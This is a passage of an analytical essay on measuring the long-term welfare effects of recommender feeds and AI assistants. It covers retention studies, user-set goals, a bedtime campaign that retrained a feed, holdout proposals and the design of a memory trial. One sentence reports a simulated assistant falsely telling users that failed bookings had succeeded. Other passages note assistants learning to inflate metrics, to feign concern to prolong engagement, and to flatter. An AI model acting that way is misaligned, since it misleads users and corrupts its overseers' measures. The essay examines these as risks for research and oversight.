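The case for retention is that people eventually stop using things that waste their time. Two experiments in Cunningham and colleagues' paper give this some support, though stopping either one after a month would have led to the wrong conclusion. Facebook kept a random group of users on a feed with fewer quality filters. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising.

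Two years is too long to wait for a training signal, so companies look for earlier signals that predict the later one. Pinterest, a service for finding and saving images, uses saves that people return to. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a test on 24 million users in which the company's ranking change raised the number of active users by 0.1%.

*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a Meta survey that asked viewers how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the video they had just seen. Adding the answer to a model that predicted who would return the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Asking whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests did not detectably improve the predictions. In a 14-day test of the new signal, visits per user rose by 0.03% and reports of bad content fell by 1.4%.

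Once Meta had a person's past behaviour, knowing whether they thought a video was worth their time did not help it predict whether they would come back, which casts doubt on retention as a measure of value. Ranking Reels videos by how well they matched people's interests still seems to have improved retention. The two findings are compatible, since a better feed can bring slightly more people back even if one person's answer about one video predicts little. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not establish any long-run benefit to users.

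*Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that people may also return out of habit or compulsion, or because they lack alternatives. A person who can't stop watching could truthfully tell Meta that they are very likely to return. Memory could raise an assistant's retention just by making the assistant harder to leave. People may also leave because the assistant helped them. A student who passes an exam or a widower who starts seeing friends again may stop opening the app, and a company that trains for retention would count both as failures.

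### Goals the user sets

The dating app Hinge has a feature called "We Met" that asks users about the dates they have been on. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's commentary *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* gives it as an example of a survey about what users came for. Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", so a couple who leave the app together count as a success. The commentary does not report whether the feature has led to better matches.

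An assistant could work similarly. A user might say in January that they want to pass a statistics course in June. In June the company would ask whether they passed, and reward the kinds of conversation that tended to come before a pass. The user would decide what counts as success, which is a great advantage. But the company would get only one answer after perhaps 60 conversations, so it would be hard to tell which of them helped, and people who set easy goals would make the assistant look good.

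An assistant could also learn to convince people that they had succeeded when they had not, as one did in Williams and colleagues' simulation by reporting failed bookings as successful. Checking an exam mark or an airline's confirmation would reveal this, but most personal goals have no such record. People also change their goals for good reasons. If a runner drops a marathon after an injury, that should not count as a failure of the assistant.

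None of these measures is safe to rely on alone. A company would probably do best to train the assistant on two or three and keep at least one only for testing, because the assistant has had no chance to learn to inflate a measure that was not used in its training.

### A bedtime campaign that retrained the feed

Changes a company makes for users' benefit can become training data. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms recruited 28 celebrities to record videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week for a random 10% of its users, until each user had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, posted in June 2026, compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 from the control group.

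During the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, although only 18% of the treated group received a reminder. In the eighth week after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group.

The researchers think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrities. It seldom showed them celebrity videos, so it had few reactions with which to correct its estimate. The reminders produced those reactions, and over the next two months the system shifted treated users' feeds away from books and cars and towards games, anime and sport, which tended to appear in the feeds of people who liked celebrity content.

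Random assignment makes the rise in use convincing, but the explanation is an inference, since the researchers did not observe the system updating itself. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender does not control, stayed the same, and this fits their explanation. However, the changes in the feed were tiny. The share of games videos, for example, rose from 3.9% to 4.1%, which seems unlikely to make people stay on the app much longer. The researchers attribute much of the effect to better choices within each category, and people did become more likely to watch what the system recommended. That would also happen if friendly celebrities had made people fonder of the app, which the researchers can't fully rule out.

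They did not measure sleep or mood, so they can't say whether the extra viewing harmed anyone. But the extra viewing was the opposite of what the platform had publicly set out to achieve.

A company could run into the same problem with an assistant that checks on lonely users. If people respond warmly and the company trains on the conversations, the assistant may learn to express concern because it keeps people talking. The company could guard against this by leaving those conversations out of training and continuing to compare the groups for months after the check-ins stop.

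### Better Feeds and year-long holdouts

A company also needs long comparisons to notice this kind of drift. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025), proposals from a working group of researchers and industry experts, would require platforms to continuously run holdout experiments lasting 12 months or longer, publish the aggregate results and have them independently audited.

The other proposals cover disclosure and choice. Platforms would publish the data and weights behind their rankings, how they measure long-term value to users, and the metrics they use to judge their product teams. They would have to offer a choice of recommender systems, including at least one optimised for long-term value, and minors would get such a system by default. A version for governments worldwide extends that default to everyone and adds a duty to measure and disclose harms to groups at particular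 risk.

The requirement about product teams may matter more than it seems, because if a company promises to value satisfaction but pays bonuses for time spent, its engineers will presumably try to increase time spent. An audit would also make it harder for a company to drop an unwelcome study without explanation, as US school districts allege Meta did with Project Mercury.

Platforms may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms have no holdout that lasts longer than a business quarter, according to the Institute's commentary. Long holdouts are hard for small services, which need most of their users for testing new features. Short tests also tend to overstate the benefit of the winning change. If a company tries 50 changes that do nothing and launches the one with the best result, that result will be due to luck, and a holdout should show no improvement.

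However, a year-long holdout measures the combined effect of everything the company changed, so a helpful change can hide a harmful one. It also shows effects on welfare only if somebody asks the holdout group about their welfare.

Assistants improve so quickly that keeping a holdout group on a year-old version would mainly measure the effect of using a worse model. A company could instead give the holdout group each new model but withhold one feature, such as memory, or one stage of training, such as the stage that uses thumbs-up ratings.

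### A trial for an assistant

To find out whether memory does more harm in an assistant that its maker has trained for approval, researchers need four groups:

| | Trained on ratings given at once | Trained on judgments given a week later |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory on** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Memory off** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

All four assistants should start from the same model and have the same instructions about tailoring answers, because in the DeepMind trial such instructions may have affected people before the assistant had anything to remember about them. The researchers should train each assistant only on data from users in its own condition. If one group's ratings were used to train a shared model, the other groups' assistants would change too, and the comparison would understate the effect.

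The trial should last at least six months. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), by a team that runs a news recommender for research, found little or no published work on how long a change takes to affect users' experience or how long its effects last. Participants would report their mood several times a week and their loneliness each month. Short daily diaries would record human contact better than recall at the end of the trial. To measure considered satisfaction, participants could reread an old conversation and say whether they are glad they had it. Researchers should also record the use of other assistants, since someone whose assistant doesn't retain past conversations may switch to one that does.

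Participants would have to know that some versions may flatter them, but not which version they have. Researchers should also agree in advance when to stop the trial if one group is doing clearly worse.

#### How many people it would take

For a comparison of two equal groups, the usual formula is

n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. (Akbulut and colleagues' plan for 380 people per group is about twice what this formula gives for 0.30 SD, so they presumably set a stricter standard.)

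Baseline measures reduce the required sample sizes considerably. Much of the variation in loneliness between people in June already existed in January, so researchers can remove that part of the noise by asking everyone in January and adjusting for the answers. If the two answers have a correlation of r, this multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r². If r is 0.7, which is plausible for a stable trait but only an assumption here, the factor is 0.51. Averaging three follow-up surveys lowers it to 0.31, if all the surveys correlate equally and the effect is the same at each.

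| Effect (SD) | Similar to | People per group | With a baseline | With a baseline and three follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Satisfaction with other people after three weeks of sycophancy | 390 | 200 | 120 |
| 0.10 | Loneliness after two weeks without assistants | 1,600 | 800 | 490 |
| 0.06 | Mood after leaving Facebook | 4,400 | 2,200 | 1,400 |
| 0.02 | A third of the Facebook effect | 39,000 | 20,000 | 12,000 |

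An effect of 0.06 SD is a reasonable target. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to feed ranking typically move wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months, and a Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in wellbeing after six months of a major ranking change.

Suppose memory makes people 0.06 SD lonelier when the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, and has no effect otherwise. Comparing groups 1 and 3 would take 4,400 people in each. To show that memory's effect depends on the training, researchers must compare the gap between groups 1 and 3 with the gap between groups 2 and 4. Both gaps are uncertain, so this takes twice as many people per group, or about 35,000 in all. Measuring loneliness at baseline and at three follow-ups would cut the total to about 11,000. If 30% of participants drop out, the researchers must recruit 15,500, and a stricter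 significance threshold to allow for four main outcomes would raise that to about 22,000.

This sample is more than ten times the size of Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, but fewer than one in 20,000 of the people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. So in practice the trial probably needs a company's cooperation and, for the same reasons as a holdout, an outside audit.

Academics could run a useful study with far fewer people if they could predict who is vulnerable. An average effect of 0.06 SD might come from an effect of 0.60 SD in one user in ten and none in the rest. If a test at the start identified those users, for example by having people choose between agreeable and critical replies, researchers would need only 44 of them in each group to detect the effect of memory. They would have to screen about 440 people per group to find them, instead of studying 4,400. They would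 also have to name the vulnerable group before seeing the results, because anyone who checks enough subgroups afterwards will find one that looks harmed.

### Who decides what is good for people?

A company that optimises an assistant for welfare has to decide what welfare is, and many people would not want a company to make that decision. Suppose users of one version of an assistant see their friends less often but feel just as happy. Some of them may be isolated without realising it, while others may have wanted more time alone. If the company trains the assistant to encourage them all to see their friends more, it will interfere in the lives of people who never asked for help. An assistant that hundreds of millions of people consult could also spread one company's idea of a good life.

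Companies can't avoid such choices. Whoever decides how much a reply counts relative to a like has already decided what people will see, and training an assistant for thumbs-ups favours pleasing people over correcting them. That doesn't justify every intervention, though. Giving people what they click on may serve them badly, but it at least keeps the company from judging how they live.

*Better Feeds* tries to avoid the problem by asking users. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) defines its aim as people's own "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", and treats the settings users choose as the best evidence of these. Where few people use the settings, platforms could rely on surveys or on small panels of users who discuss at length what the system should do. Widespread regret or loss of self-control would be a sign that the platform had misjudged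 what users want.

With this approach, the person who wants more time alone can say so. But someone still has to write the questions and decide whether what people say they want overrides what they later do. People who have grown used to flattery may also endorse it on reflection. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, a small majority chose the sycophantic assistant after trying all three, so the assistant people choose may not be the one that protects their friendships.

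The objection has much less force when a company uses welfare measures only to test releases. An assistant trained to reduce loneliness might keep urging people who are content alone to call their families. A company that checks whether a new version makes users lonelier doesn't have to tell anyone how to live. It only has to judge that making people lonelier is bad. It must still decide what to do when a version improves mood but reduces human contact. If it publishes both results, as *Better Feeds* proposes for holdouts, users and regulators can at least dispute the decision.
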